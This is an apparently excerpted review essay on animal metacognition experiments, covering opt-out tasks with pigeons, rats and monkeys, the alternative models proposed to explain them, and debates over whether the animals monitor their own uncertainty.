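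These payoffs put the threshold at one half, before counting the time-out. A pigeon that had forgotten the sample and guessed among the three stimuli would earn two pellets on average, so it had good reason to take the guaranteed three pellets instead.

The pigeons were less accurate after longer delays. They often opted out on those trials when the opt-out appeared beside the test, but not when it appeared before the test. Response competition could produce the frequent opting out, because the pigeons could see the three stimuli and the opt-out together. That result alone would have looked like the beginnings of metacognition.

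The pigeons' failure in the second arrangement may have more to do with the procedure than with metacognition. The delay was just as long in both arrangements, and a pigeon could have learned to opt out after long waits without consulting its memory. The birds failed to use even this public cue. Perhaps they found it hard to connect an early peck with food that depended on a test still to come.

Sutton and Shettleworth returned to the question in 2008 and first checked that pigeons responded sensibly to the rewards. The birds preferred a gamble on 12 pellets to a sure 5 when the gamble was likely to succeed, and switched to the sure 5 when it wasn't. The experimenters then gave 12 pellets for a right answer and 5 for opting out, so opting out was the better choice when the chance of being right was below 5/12, or about 42%. The pigeons still didn't avoid the longer delays when the choice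 came before the test.

The timing of the offer seems to have greatly affected how often they opted out. When the opt-out came before the test, they used it on about 3% of trials with no delay. In a further experiment, when it appeared beside the test, they used it about 57% of the time. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, says the 1999 study suggested that pigeons might show signs of metacognition, and the 2008 study cast doubt on this.

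### A late advantage in a few pigeons

An experiment published in 2011 found that pigeons were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take, when the choice came before the test. The bird saw a light for two or eight seconds and later had to peck red for one duration and green for the other. In between, it saw a vertical line, a horizontal line or both. Pecking one line brought on the test, and pecking the other brought food at once. On a quarter of trials only the test line appeared, so the bird had to take the test. On another quarter only the food line appeared, and on the remaining half both lines appeared and the bird could choose. A right answer earned eight seconds at the grain hopper, and opting out earned four.

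The pigeons had already practised with each line on its own, so forced trials were familiar. In the first 20 sessions with a choice, they got between 80% and 90% right whether or not they had chosen the test. They opted out 55% of the time, although a bird with 85% accuracy would average 6.8 seconds of grain by taking the test and four seconds by declining it. Opting out got them less food without raising their accuracy, much like the subject who opts out at random.

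The experimenters also left out the light on some trials, so that the birds had nothing to remember. The birds opted out no more often than usual, and when they took the test they answered "short" about 87% of the time. Seeing no light is more like seeing a brief one than a long one, so the birds may have had an answer ready, in which case the result doesn't show that they failed to notice missing knowledge.

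The advantage appeared only after at least 50 sessions, some of them with a ten-second delay before the lines. In a later phase that mixed trials with and without this delay, five pigeons got 81% of chosen tests and 73% of forced tests right when there was no delay. With the delay, they got 50% and 54% right, about what they would get by guessing between two colours.

Iwasaki and colleagues object that such long training gave the birds time to learn that opting out is the better choice after long delays. This may well explain the behavior of two of the pigeons, which opted out much more after ten seconds. One of them did so almost every time, leaving only six chosen tests from which to judge its accuracy. But learning about delays can't explain an advantage among trials with no delay. Something that varied between those trials affected both the birds' choices and their accuracy. It could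 have been memory, or just whether the bird had been watching the light.

The experiment gave the birds little reason to opt out after the long delay, when one would most expect them to. A bird that guessed between the two colours averaged four seconds of grain, the same as it got for opting out, so opting out only spared it the extra eight-second wait after an error. Across the group, the birds opted out only slightly more often as the delay increased.

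The birds' choices on no-delay trials are harder to justify. If they declined about half of these trials, the formula for declined trials implies that they would have passed about 65% of the tests they turned down. They were still less likely to pass those tests than the ones they took. But the advantage comes from a handful of birds after many weeks of training, and I would not put much weight on it.

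### Hints for pigeons, and what a failure is worth

Iwasaki and colleagues suspect that matching to sample is too demanding for pigeons, because the sample changes on every trial and the bird has to keep the latest one separate from those before it. They instead trained pigeons to peck three items in an order that stayed the same from trial to trial. A pigeon could ask for a hint, which showed the next correct item but made food at the end less certain.

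Two of four pigeons asked for more hints early in learning a new sequence than later. They also asked for more hints when their accuracy was low on the trials without hints, which served as forced trials. However, the hint button appeared beside the task, so response competition could again have affected their choices.

In a second experiment, the pigeons chose, before each list appeared, whether to have a trial with or without hints. The colour of a start key told them whether the list would be familiar or new. Two of the four chose hints more often before new lists, and one of them did so from the earliest test sessions. The birds had learned the start keys and the hint buttons separately, so they couldn't have been repeating a rewarded combination. Iwasaki and colleagues take this as evidence that the pigeons weren't relying on public cues. I think that claim is too strong, because the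 key's colour was a public cue to which list was coming. Comparing new lists with familiar ones has the same weakness as comparing long delays with short ones. The evidence would avoid this weakness only if the birds asked for hints selectively within one kind of list.

A result from large-billed crows has the same problem. In a matching task, the crows chose whether to take the test before it began. They opted out more after long delays than after short ones, but they could have done so by judging the length of the delay.

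Some researchers argue from the pigeons' failures that monkeys must be doing something more sophisticated than learning associations. Pigeons learn associations well, so they should have learned to opt out if that were enough. Crystal doesn't accept this, since a better procedure may still get pigeons to opt out. Capuchins, for example, hardly used the opt-out in earlier experiments, but when a 2016 experiment made answering riskier, they opted out in line with what they could see.

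### Monkeys judging moving dots

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, compared forced and free trials under much tighter control. Two rhesus monkeys watched a patch of moving dots and judged which of two opposite directions it was moving in. Some dots moved together and the rest moved at random. The share moving together, called the motion strength, ranged from zero to 51.2%, and the display lasted between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds. The experimenters could therefore set the difficulty of each trial and compare forced and free trials that were equally hard.

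After the dots disappeared, the monkey had to keep its eyes on a central spot for 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. When the spot vanished, the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. A right answer earned a drink, while an error led only to a short time-out. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Looking at it earned a smaller but guaranteed drink.

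The monkey couldn't know while the dots were moving whether the sure drink would be on offer. The sure target was missing from half of all trials, so if the monkey stopped paying attention, it had an even chance of having to guess. Missing this often also made the target's absence routine.

The sure drink was about 80% as large as the one for a right answer, so the threshold was about 0.8 before counting the time-out. Kiani and Shadlen chose this size to make the monkeys opt out on nearly half the trials, because their recordings of brain activity needed to include many opt-outs.

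Over 200 sessions and about 150,000 trials, the monkeys chose the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned down the sure target, they judged direction more accurately than on trials where it never appeared. This held at almost every motion strength and viewing time. Like the subject with the clock, a monkey that opted out only because the motion was weak or brief would not have shown this advantage.

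To measure the advantage, Kiani and Shadlen fitted an equation for the log odds of a right answer, ln[p/(1 − p)]. When the monkeys turned down the sure target, the log odds were higher by 0.12 plus 1.28 times the motion strength, written as a fraction. At a strength of 10% the total is about 0.25, enough to raise accuracy from 70% to 75%. The increase grew with motion strength, which fits the bottom of the table above. When there is hardly any motion to see, even a monkey that monitors itself well has few good trials to select.

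But two displays with the same motion strength aren't identical. By chance, one may contain a clearer burst of motion in the right direction. A monkey could opt out of the less clear displays, and so could an observer with a good enough view. So in 114 of the sessions, half the trials at each strength used the same sequence of dots every time. The monkeys were still more accurate when they had turned down the sure target. They couldn't have used differences between those displays to choose which trials to decline, so the difference in accuracy must have come from the monkeys themselves.

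That is good evidence that the monkeys used something other than the stimulus. It could still have been something fairly crude, such as drowsiness, which makes a monkey less accurate and might also make it more willing to take an easy drink.

### A model of the choice, and the neurons behind it

Kiani and Shadlen's model keeps a running total of evidence that begins at zero. Motion one way pushes the total up and motion the other way pushes it down, with random noise added at each moment. The total stops changing when it reaches an upper or lower bound, or when the dots disappear. Its sign then determines the answer. The model converts the size of the total and the time taken into the odds of being right, and it opts out when those odds are too low.

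Because of the noise, the same dots can produce a large total on one trial and a small one on the next. A monkey that opts out when the total is small will avoid many of its mistakes even when every trial shows the same dots.

The researchers set the model's three adjustable parameters using accuracy on forced trials and the rate of opting out on free trials. They then used the model to predict how accurate the monkeys would be when they turned the sure target down, and the prediction accounted for 95% of the variation in those results. This is a better test than fitting all the data at once. It also bears on the worry about removing the sure target on forced trials. If its absence had badly disrupted the monkeys, the researchers would have fitted the model to forced scores that were too low, and the model should have underestimated accuracy on the free trials where the monkeys turned the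 sure target down.

The recordings came from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a brain region whose activity tracks evidence for one eye movement over another. Before the sure target appeared, a neuron tended to fire strongly if the monkey later chose one direction and weakly if it later chose the opposite one. When firing was in between, the monkey was more likely to take the sure drink. This relationship held even among trials with identical dots. General drowsiness wouldn't readily explain it, since unusually high and unusually low firing both went with fewer opt-outs.

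*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* describes a later experiment with the same kind of task, in which researchers used a laser to suppress a small cluster of motion-sensitive neurons on half the trials. This temporarily biased both the monkeys' judgements of direction and their confidence, as one would expect if both are based on the same evidence.

These recordings come about as close as an experiment can to observing a private signal, since nobody could read the state of those neurons from the screen. Kiani and Shadlen nevertheless prefer a low-level explanation. They suggest that a monkey could learn from rewards to associate intermediate levels of this activity with choosing the sure target. The dolphin may have learned about its tones in the same way, but the monkey's cue would be inside its own brain. They say this removes the need for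 a metacognitive explanation, though they allow that an animal with a conscious sense of certainty might base it on the same signals.

Whether that counts as metacognition depends on Crystal and Foote's distinction between using an inner state and knowing about it. It would count under Hampton's broader definition, since the monkeys declined the trials they were more likely to get wrong. Response competition is also still possible because, although the sure target appeared after the monkey had seen the motion, all three targets were on the screen when it moved its eyes.

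## Rats judging durations, and models that reproduce their results

In the rat experiment already mentioned, which Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal of the University of Georgia published in 2007, the rats could decline a test before the levers for answering it came out. Noises of 2, 2.44, 2.97 and 3.62 seconds counted as short, and noises of 4.42, 5.38, 6.56 and 8 seconds counted as long. The two middle durations were the hardest to classify.

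When the noise ended, the rat had to poke its nose into a lit hole. On two thirds of trials, two holes lit up. Poking one brought out the two levers for the test, and poking the other cancelled the test. On the remaining third of trials, only the test hole lit up, so the rat had to take the test. A right answer earned six pellets, declining the test earned three, and an error earned none.

This order has an advantage over the tasks with dots and pixel boxes, because a rat can't waver between two levers that haven't appeared yet. But it has already heard the noise, so it can still decide whether to take the test based on how long the noise seemed to last.

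In *Metacognition in the Rat* (2007), Foote and Crystal claimed the first demonstration that rats know when they don't know an answer. Their evidence came from three of eight rats, which declined the test more often as the noises' durations got harder to judge. These rats' accuracy also fell with difficulty, and it fell further on forced tests than on tests they had chosen. The other five rats took the test about 98% of the time when they could have declined it. Foote and Crystal thought these five had not learned what the holes did, and counted them neither for nor against metacognition.

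### What a rat could gain by declining

With these rewards, opting out earns more on average only when a rat's chance of being right is below one half, which is its chance if it guesses. So even a rat that could judge its own accuracy perfectly would have gained nothing by opting out. If it knew it was usually wrong about a certain noise, it would have done better to press the other lever.

Declining barely saved time either, since Foote (2010), in *Play It Again*, a doctoral thesis, gives the gap between trials as about eight minutes. (The thesis puts the reward for declining at one pellet in its text and three in its diagram. One pellet would have made declining a plain loss.)

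A blogger at Putanumonit noticed the problem in a critical post that is also called *Metacognition in the Rat*. If a right answer had earned five pellets instead of six, a guess would have earned two and a half on average, and a rat that recognised when it was guessing could have gained half a pellet each time it declined the test instead. With the reward at six, the five rats that Foote and Crystal set aside came closest to what a rat with perfect self-monitoring should have done.

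The other three rats lost food by declining tests. The blogger read their results off the paper's charts. One rat declined almost none of the easiest tests and about 15% of the hardest, another about 20% and 45%, and the third about 40% and 70%. The third rat got at least 95% of the easiest tests right when it had to take them, so taking one it declined would have earned it about 5.7 pellets on average, instead of the three it got for declining.

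According to the Putanumonit post, even a rat that rarely declined the hardest noises got about 75% of them right when it could decline, and just under 50% when it couldn't. For the rat that declined 15%, forced accuracy should have been at least 0.85 × 75%, or about 64%, even if it would have got every declined test wrong. Declining the trials it would have failed therefore can't explain a drop to 50%. Perhaps the missing hole put the rat off, or perhaps it had too few hard trials for the percentages to mean much.

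The blogger suggests that the rats used the opt-out as an answer for "medium" noises, much as sceptics had said of the monkeys, and pressed a lever at random when they heard one on a forced trial. That doesn't explain the low forced scores either, because the rat that declined only 15% of the hardest noises should still have recognised most of the others and scored about 71% when forced.

### A rat made of habits

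In 2008 Smith's group developed a response-competition model of this task. The model has four steps and includes no self-monitoring.

1. **The rat hears the noise imperfectly.** The range from 2 to 8 seconds has 71 steps, each 2% longer than the last. On every trial a random error moves the noise up or down the scale. The error has a standard deviation of 18 steps, so a noise of 3.62 seconds seems to last anywhere from 2.5 to 5.2 seconds on about two thirds of trials.
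2. **Each lever has a strength that depends on how long the noise seemed.** The rat has learned the two ends of the range best. The habit of answering "short" is strongest at 2 seconds and weakens as the noise seems longer, and the habit of answering "long" weakens in the same way from 8 seconds inwards.
3. **The opt-out has the same strength everywhere.** It brings food whatever the noise was, so the rat is always slightly drawn to it.
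4. **The strongest response wins.** On forced trials the opt-out is missing, and the stronger of the two levers wins.

For a noise that seems to lie d steps from one end, the strength of that end's lever is

**strength = e^(−0.098d)**

and the strength of the opt-out is 0.11. The group found these two numbers by fitting the model.

When the rat correctly hears an easy noise of 2 seconds, "short" has a strength of 1 and "long" about 0.001, so the rat answers "short". A borderline noise of 3.62 seconds, also heard correctly, lies 30 steps from the short end and 40 from the long end, which gives "short" a strength of 0.05 and "long" 0.02. Both are weaker than 0.11, so the rat opts out.

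The opt-out is stronger than either lever for any noise that seems to last between about 3.1 and 5.1 seconds. With the errors of hearing included, the model gives these results for the four short noises (those for the long ones are a mirror image):

| Noise | Tests declined | Accuracy on tests chosen | Accuracy on forced tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 s | 10% | 99.5% | 97% |
| 2.44 s | 22% | 98% | 92% |
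| 2.97 s | 38% | 90% | 80% |
| 3.62 s | 50% | 67% | 61% |

The simulated rat shows both of the usual signs of metacognition. It declines the test more often when the noise is harder to classify, and it is more accurate on tests it chose to take than on forced ones, even when the noises are the same length.

The advantage appears because the same noise can seem longer or shorter from one trial to the next. A noise of 3.62 seconds is short, so the simulated rat would get it wrong whenever it seems longer than 4 seconds. In most of those cases the noise still seems shorter than 5.1 seconds, and the rat declines the trial. As a result, it declines 58% of the trials it would have got wrong and only 44% of those it would have got right. The rat responds to how long the noise seemed, without estimating its own certainty, and middling noises happen to be the ones it often gets wrong.

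Crystal and Foote quickly accepted, in 2009, that the new model applied to their rats, and they raised the same objection to other people's experiments. Crystal later recalled that they had been planning to test the rats on new stimuli until models of this kind undermined the project.

They may even have conceded slightly too much. Smith's group had shown that the habit model could copy the results of a simulated animal that monitored its uncertainty, to within half a percentage point on average, but they had not fitted the model to the rats' own choices. As with the two models of Murph's choices, the match is close because both simulated animals have nearly the same two cut-offs. Neither would produce the real rats' strangely low scores on forced trials.

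The model also leaves out a step in the experiment, where the rat had to choose between two holes before it could press a lever. The levers' strengths can affect that choice only if some of the strength passes back to the hole that brings the levers out. This is an extra assumption, but a reasonable one, because animals do learn chains of this kind.

In a thesis, Foote looked for an experiment whose results the model couldn't reproduce. Rats could now ask to hear the noise again before they answered. Foote reasoned that a rat's performance goes up and down, and that a rat aware of this would ask for a repeat when it was doing badly. Its accuracy should then be lower after a requested repeat than after a forced one, because experimenters impose repeats at good moments and bad ones alike. This happened with the hard noises, and in 2010 Foote concluded that the rats had metacognition. When the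 study appeared in a journal two years later, Foote and Crystal were more cautious. In a passage that the Putanumonit post quotes, they say that other parts of the data did not fit metacognition, and that the results cast doubt on earlier findings, including their own.

### Putting a price on the gamble

In *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) describe a second model, which they call behavioural economic. It assumes that an animal learns how much reward each response brings for each perceived duration of noise, then makes the response that brings the most. They had built the model to explain how rewards affect animals' timing, and it has no component specifically for uncertainty.

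Applied directly to the rats, the model fails. Pressing the better lever is always worth at least three pellets on average, so the simulated rat never opts out. To fix this, Jozefowiez and colleagues suppose that six pellets are worth less than twice as much to a rat as three. A reward of A pellets has a value of A^c, where c is below 1 for an animal that dislikes risk. The rat should then take the test only if

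p × 6^c > 3^c, that is, if **p > (1/2)^c.**

They used the forced tests to set the amount of error in the rats' hearing, then chose the c that best matched how often the rats declined. That c was 0.46, which raises the threshold from 50% to about 73%. With these values, the simulated rat declines noises that seem to last between about 3.1 and 5.1 seconds. The habit model had almost the same cut-offs, although its strengths come from a different principle.

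The simulated rat declines the test on about 11% of the easiest noises and 47% of the hardest. The three real rats averaged roughly 20% and 43%, so the model is close on the hardest noises but declines too few of the easiest. It also predicts higher accuracy on chosen tests than on forced ones at every duration, whereas the rats showed this only on the hardest. Jozefowiez and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches but say their main point holds, because a model without metacognition still produced both of the accepted signs of it.

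Smith's group set the strength of the opt-out in the habit model to the value that fit best, 0.11, without explaining why it should be that value. Jozefowiez and colleagues derive the rat's choice from the pellets and its attitude to risk, so they can predict what should happen if the experimenter changes the rewards. If rats got one pellet for declining, for instance, the threshold would be (1/6)^0.46, or about 44%, and they should stop declining.

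The weak point is the assumption that rats dislike risk. The 2007 paper mentioned evidence that rats in a similar situation prefer to gamble, as the Putanumonit post points out. Jozefowiez and colleagues estimated c from the same choices it is meant to explain, and a value that fits the average of three rats can't fit the five that almost never declined. A better method would have been to measure each rat's taste for risk separately, using gambles whose odds the experimenter controls. Sutton and Shettleworth had done something like this with their pigeons.

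### Should opting out earn food?

Smith's group concluded from their model that experimenters should stop giving food for opting out. They could point to an experiment in which opting out brought no food and rats did not opt out selectively on the hardest stimuli. Foote and Crystal's rats, which did get food for opting out, had seemed to opt out selectively. This fits the idea that the food caused the selective opting out, but two experiments with different tasks can't settle it.

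In a companion article, *Reinforcement and Metacognition* (2009), Jozefowiez and colleagues reply, much as Hampton did, that an animal needs a reason to opt out. They imagine a quiz show that offers $1,000 for saying which of two football teams won a championship. A wrong answer and "don't know" both lead to another question, so even a contestant who knows she has no idea should guess.

They are right about that, but food isn't necessarily the reason. The quiz show had no penalty for errors, whereas the time-outs in Smith's experiments gave the monkeys a reason to skip hard trials.

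However, Smith's group showed that taking the food away doesn't solve the problem that worried them. In another simulation, they gave the opt-out no food, only a small constant attraction because nothing bad ever followed it. The simulated animal became reluctant to answer on stimuli it had often got wrong. This model reproduced the behavior of a self-monitoring animal on the pixel-box task about as closely as the first model had on the noise task. The group concluded that experimenters must also stop the animal from connecting its errors with particular stimuli, which is why they thought delayed feedback was so important.

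Jozefowiez and colleagues think this line of attack is mistaken. They argue that every animal in every experiment acts for some reward. Researchers who test whether animals can count accept that the animals are working for food, but worry that they may be using something that varies with number, such as the total area of the dots. Jozefowiez and colleagues argue that the question about metacognition is similarly what information the animal uses when it opts out, regardless of its motive.

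This seems the better of the two views. Rewarding the opt-out doesn't teach the animal which trials to skip. In the habit model, the opt-out's pull is constant, so the rat would decline easy and hard noises alike if the levers' pull did not weaken towards the middle durations. But the size of the reward still matters. Foote and Crystal's three pellets equalled the average return from guessing, so they could learn little from whether a rat declined.

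### Whether a noisy impression counts as monitoring

Both models assume that the rat acts on how long the noise seemed to last. How much the models prove depends on whether that is already a kind of self-monitoring, and researchers disagree about this.

Crystal and Foote don't count acting on an impression of the noise as metacognition, just as they don't count acting on a weak memory. They call the rat's impression a primary representation and say metacognition needs a secondary one, about the first. They cite the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who separates thoughts about the world from thoughts about oneself. "That noise lasted about four seconds" is the first kind, and "I can't tell whether that noise was short" is the second. The models require only thoughts of the first kind. Crystal and Foote then apply Morgan's canon, an old rule in animal psychology that one shouldn't explain behaviour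 by a higher mental process if a lower one will do.

Hampton's distinction between public cues and private signals gives a less clear answer. An observer with a stopwatch knows that the noise lasted 3.62 seconds, but can't know that it seemed like five to the rat on that trial. The rat's impression is private in that sense, and it lets the rat opt out of trials where it would make errors the observer couldn't have predicted. But the impression is still information about the noise, and the rat can use it without any idea of how reliable its hearing is.

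The economic model makes it harder to distinguish learned reward values from confidence. When a noise seems to last a certain time, the value of pressing "short" is the chance that the noise really was short, multiplied by the value of six pellets. That chance is also the rat's chance of being right. Jozefowiez and colleagues say there is no room for uncertainty in the model, because the simulated rat always makes the response with the highest value. But those values rise and fall with the probability of success, as most people would want a measure of confidence to do. The model predicts the same choices whether the rat has learned the values from past rewards without representing its confidence at all, or is consulting a sense of how sure it is.

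An experiment could distinguish these explanations by changing how reliable the rat's hearing is without changing the noises. For example, a flashing light could distract the rat on some trials. A rat that goes only by how long a noise seems should still decline noises that seem to last between 3.1 and 5.1 seconds, while one that tracks its own reliability should decline a wider range when the light is flashing. The wider range would have to appear the first few times the rat met the light, because after that the rat could simply have learned that the light means fewer rewards.

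Crystal has asked more generally for someone to write down the steps by which a self-monitoring animal would reach its choice. Researchers now have several working models without metacognition and hardly any explicit models with it, so "metacognition" has come to mean whatever the models without it can't explain. With the steps written down, modellers could look for an experiment in which a self-monitoring animal and one without metacognition would behave differently.

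### When self-monitoring is worth having

*When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) uses a simulation to examine when an animal would benefit from judging its chances of success. Each simulated animal faces 100 opt-out choices in its lifetime. Opting out always yields a reward of 1, a successful attempt yields R, and a failed attempt yields nothing. The chance of success varies from one choice to the next.

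The animals differ in two inherited traits. The first is a fixed bias towards attempting the task or avoiding it. The second, which Watson calls metacognition, is how accurately an animal can estimate its current chance of success. An animal adds its bias to its estimate, multiplies the sum by R, and attempts the task if the result is above 1. Animals lose points for accurate estimation, between 5 and 20 over a lifetime if their accuracy is perfect. Those that earn more points leave more offspring, whose traits mutate slightly. After at least 250 generations, Watson looks at which traits have spread.

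Some arithmetic with Watson's settings shows what is at stake. These are the average lifetime earnings of three simple characters, before any payment for accuracy:

| Average chance of success | Reward R | How much the chance varies | Always attempts | Always opts out | Judges perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | a lot | 100 | 100 | 132 |
| 50% | 2 | little | 100 | 100 | 109 |
| 25% | 4 | little | 100 | 100 | 115 |
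| 75% | 4 | fairly widely | 300 | 100 | 302 |

In the first row, perfect judgement earns 32 extra points, well above the largest deduction for using it. In the second it earns 9, which is less than most of the deductions. When tasks are about equally difficult, there are few good or bad moments to pick out, so a fixed habit does nearly as well. In Watson's simulations, self-monitoring likewise evolved when the chance of success varied a lot, and mostly gave way to a fixed bias when it didn't.

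It also evolved strongly when the task was hard but the reward was high, even if the difficulty hardly changed. An animal in that position gains nothing by always trying, but if it never tries, it misses the occasional easy reward. Watson suggests, as an example, an omnivore that lives on plants but sometimes hunts.

In the last row, almost every attempt is worth making, so an animal that never considers its chances loses only two points in three hundred compared with one that does. When Watson fixed the animals' accuracy at different levels and let only the bias evolve, their earnings stayed about the same.

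Watson leaves aside how an animal estimates its chances, and suggests that the results would probably be the same if it estimated the size of the reward instead. A rat that had learned how much reward to expect for each apparent duration would therefore count as a good self-monitor in the simulation. The simulation can show when telling good trials from bad is useful, but not whether an animal that does so knows anything about itself.

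The rats' rewards correspond to R = 2, as in the first two rows, but a rat with two levers always has at least an even chance of success, while Watson's animals sometimes have almost none. A rat could therefore do as well by always taking the test as it could with perfect judgement. More possible answers would change that, because a guess would succeed less often. In 2017 another group gave rats a memory test with either two or six possible answers, and the rats used the opt-out sensibly only when there were six.

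## Monkeys offered the opt-out before the test appears

Foote and Crystal's rats chose before the levers came out, but they had already heard the noise, and its length was a good guide to how hard the test would be. A memory test can remove that cue. If a monkey sees a picture and then waits for a fixed time, every trial looks much the same to an observer, but the monkey will remember the picture on some trials and forget it on others. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, gave two rhesus monkeys such a test and had them decide whether to take it before it appeared.

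### One trial, step by step

1. The monkey saw a single picture, the sample.
2. The picture disappeared and a delay began.
3. When the delay ended, the monkey could take the memory test or decline it. Declining brought a food it liked less but was sure to get. This choice came up on two thirds of trials. On the other third the monkey could only go on to the test.
4. If it went on, four pictures appeared and it had to pick out the sample. A right answer earned a food it liked better.

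Hampton used the same four pictures all day and four new ones the next day. A monkey had seen all four many times, so it couldn't just pick the one it had seen before and had to remember which one came last.

Before introducing the opt-out, Hampton lengthened the delay until the monkeys scored above chance but below perfect. Otherwise they might have remembered nearly every sample and had no reason to decline. The rewards also made more sense than the rats' did. A monkey that guesses among four pictures is right a quarter of the time, so declining is better than guessing whenever the lesser food is worth more than a quarter of the better one.

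The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. One monkey met Hampton's predictions in every condition of the study, and the other met them in all but one.

In the main test the delay stayed the same, so a monkey couldn't have gained this advantage by declining after long waits, as the clock-watching subject did. It also hadn't seen the four test pictures when it chose, so it couldn't have declined because it was wavering between them. If some samples were harder to remember than others, a monkey could in principle have learned to decline whenever it saw a hard one, but it would have had to relearn this every day from that day's rewards.

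### What the probes exclude

Hampton also ran probe trials, which affected the monkeys' memory in ways they had not experienced while learning to use the opt-out. On some, no sample appeared, so the monkey had nothing to remember. On others, the delay was longer or shorter than usual. The table shows what different monkeys should do on such trials. Its last column covers a later kind of probe.

| What makes the monkey decline | No sample | Longer delay | Memory strengthened in a new way |
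|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures that have gone badly | no more than usual | no more | no fewer |
| Noises or itches | no more | perhaps more | no fewer |
| Its own inattentiveness | no more | perhaps more | no fewer |
| Long waits | no more | more | no fewer |
| Anything odd about the trial | more | more | more |
| A weak or missing memory | more | more | fewer |

When there was no sample, the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. They also declined more often after long delays. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on an Arctic fox that reviews the earlier work, reports that the monkeys stayed accurate even after long delays when they could choose whether to take the test. Their accuracy matters more than the rise in declining, because a monkey could have declined based on the length of the delay, without consulting its memory.

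The delay probe is the weakest of the set because the monkeys had some experience of scoring poorly after long delays before they first saw the opt-out. Hampton had trained them by lengthening the delay until their scores fell.

The no-sample probe is better, though not perfect. An observer can see that no picture appeared, so its absence is a public cue. The monkeys had no history of losing food on such trials, so they can't have learned beforehand to decline them. But an animal might also play safe whenever something strange happens, such as a trial skipping its usual first step.

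A later experiment answers this objection well. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, tested six monkeys on their memory for locations. Again the monkeys were more accurate when they could decline. They were then tested in three new conditions, two that weakened their memory and one that strengthened it in an unfamiliar way. They declined more often in the first two and less often in the third. A monkey that declined anything odd would have declined more often in the third as well. The experiment also eases the worry that the original result came from only two animals.

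### What could still explain the result

Hampton himself points out a loophole. A monkey's alertness might vary, and the monkey might recognise the difference from its posture or general arousal. It could learn to take the test when alert and decline when not. Using only those cues, it would avoid many tests it was going to fail.

The no-sample trials count against the simple form of this idea. Suppose a monkey is alert on 70% of trials and takes the test on those. Leaving out the sample shouldn't change how alert it was beforehand, so it should still take about 70% of the no-sample tests. The real monkeys declined nearly all of them. The explanation can still hold only if the sample itself triggers the alert state and that state lasts through the delay.

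This idea has some precedent in old experiments by Hunter, which Hampton recalls. An animal in a start box saw a light go on above one of several doors and had to go to that door after a delay. Some animals "remembered" the door by keeping their bodies pointed at it. Hampton's monkeys couldn't do quite the same, because the answer was a picture that wasn't there to point at during the delay. But they could still use a posture to keep track of whether a sample had appeared.

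For a posture to explain all the results, though, it would have to start with the sample, fade as the memory faded and be absent on many of the trials the monkey was about to get wrong, even at a constant delay. Such a state would closely resemble the simplest form of introspection Hampton considers, a signal that a memory is present without any access to its content. The main difference is that a camera could record a posture. If someone could predict which tests the monkey would fail by watching only its body, the cue would be public.

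Hampton describes two richer possibilities. The monkey might call the picture to mind and judge how vivid it is, or it might try to remember seeing it. The probes can't distinguish these from the flag, because a trial with no sample leaves the monkey with no flag, no picture and no memory of seeing one.

Crystal and Foote raised a different objection, that a weak memory might directly cause a monkey to decline the test, with no monitoring in between. Two findings make this less likely. Subias and colleagues describe several studies of monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain. Because of the impairment, the monkeys' judgements about their memory or perception no longer matched the memory or perception itself, and they behaved as if they didn't know things they did know. In 2019 Hampton pointed to an experiment in which doing a competing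 mental task at the same time harmed monkeys' metacognitive judgements more than the judgements being assessed.

How often monkeys decline a test evidently can change independently of how strong their memory is, which one would not expect if declining were just an outward sign of weak memory. Still, declining may simply be a more fragile habit than answering. Monkeys get far more practice at picking a stimulus than at declining a test, and a less practised skill may suffer first when the brain is busy or damaged.

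Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams offer another explanation, which Subias and colleagues discuss. An animal in an uncertain situation may feel anxious and act to relieve the anxiety, without knowing that it lacks knowledge. This may be true, but it doesn't explain how the anxiety arises on the right trials. In Hampton's task the screen looked the same whether or not the monkey had forgotten, so something in the monkey had to register the missing memory before the monkey could feel anxious about it. The proposal is best read as a claim about what monitoring feels like, or about how little of it the animal understands.

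The zoologist Donald Griffin, who had long argued that scientists should study animal consciousness, welcomed the result. *Animals know more than we used to think*, his commentary published alongside Hampton's paper, presented it as a contribution to the scientific study of mental experience. But Hampton claimed only that the monkeys' memory worked like conscious human memory in one important respect, and wrote that one probably can't document the subjective side of memory in animals.

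### What an early offer removes, and what it costs

Offering the opt-out before the test removes hesitation between the options, response competition and any clue in how the options look, but only if the animal can't see the test yet. In a 2008 study by Suda-King, orangutans decided whether to decline before the final test, so the choice seemed prospective. But Hampton points out that the test stimuli were in plain view when they decided. The apes therefore had the same information as they would have had during the test, and could lean towards one option or look back and forth between them before they were allowed to choose.

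Other designs separate the choice to take the test from the choice of answer without hiding the test. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed six monkeys five pictures in a row. The monkeys then saw two of the five and had to touch the one that had appeared earlier. Both pictures were on the screen when the monkey decided whether to take the test, but they didn't respond to touch until it had pressed an "accept" symbol. This kept a monkey with a strong memory from touching the right picture straight away and missing the chance to decline.

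The monkeys were less accurate when the two pictures had been close together in the list, and they declined those tests more often. The pictures themselves don't show how far apart they were in the list, so varying that distance is a good way to change the difficulty without giving a visible cue.

Hesitation is harder to rule out as a cue in this design. On average the monkeys took 1,565 milliseconds to decline and 1,367 to accept. Templer and colleagues found that these times didn't vary reliably with the number of pictures in between, while the rate of declining did, and they conclude that slowness can't have been the cue. They may be right, but six monkeys is a small sample for showing that an effect is absent, and a monkey can glance back and forth without taking longer overall. Locking the pictures doesn't fully rule out response competition either. As with the rats' two holes, some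 of the attraction of a familiar picture might transfer to the symbol that unlocks it. Offering the choice before the test appears removes this source of competition, because no picture is on the screen yet.

An early offer therefore rules out more alternative explanations, but it also gives the animal less information to judge by. In a multiple-choice exam, you may recognise an answer that you couldn't recall. If you were asked before seeing the options whether you could answer the question, you might say no and be wrong.

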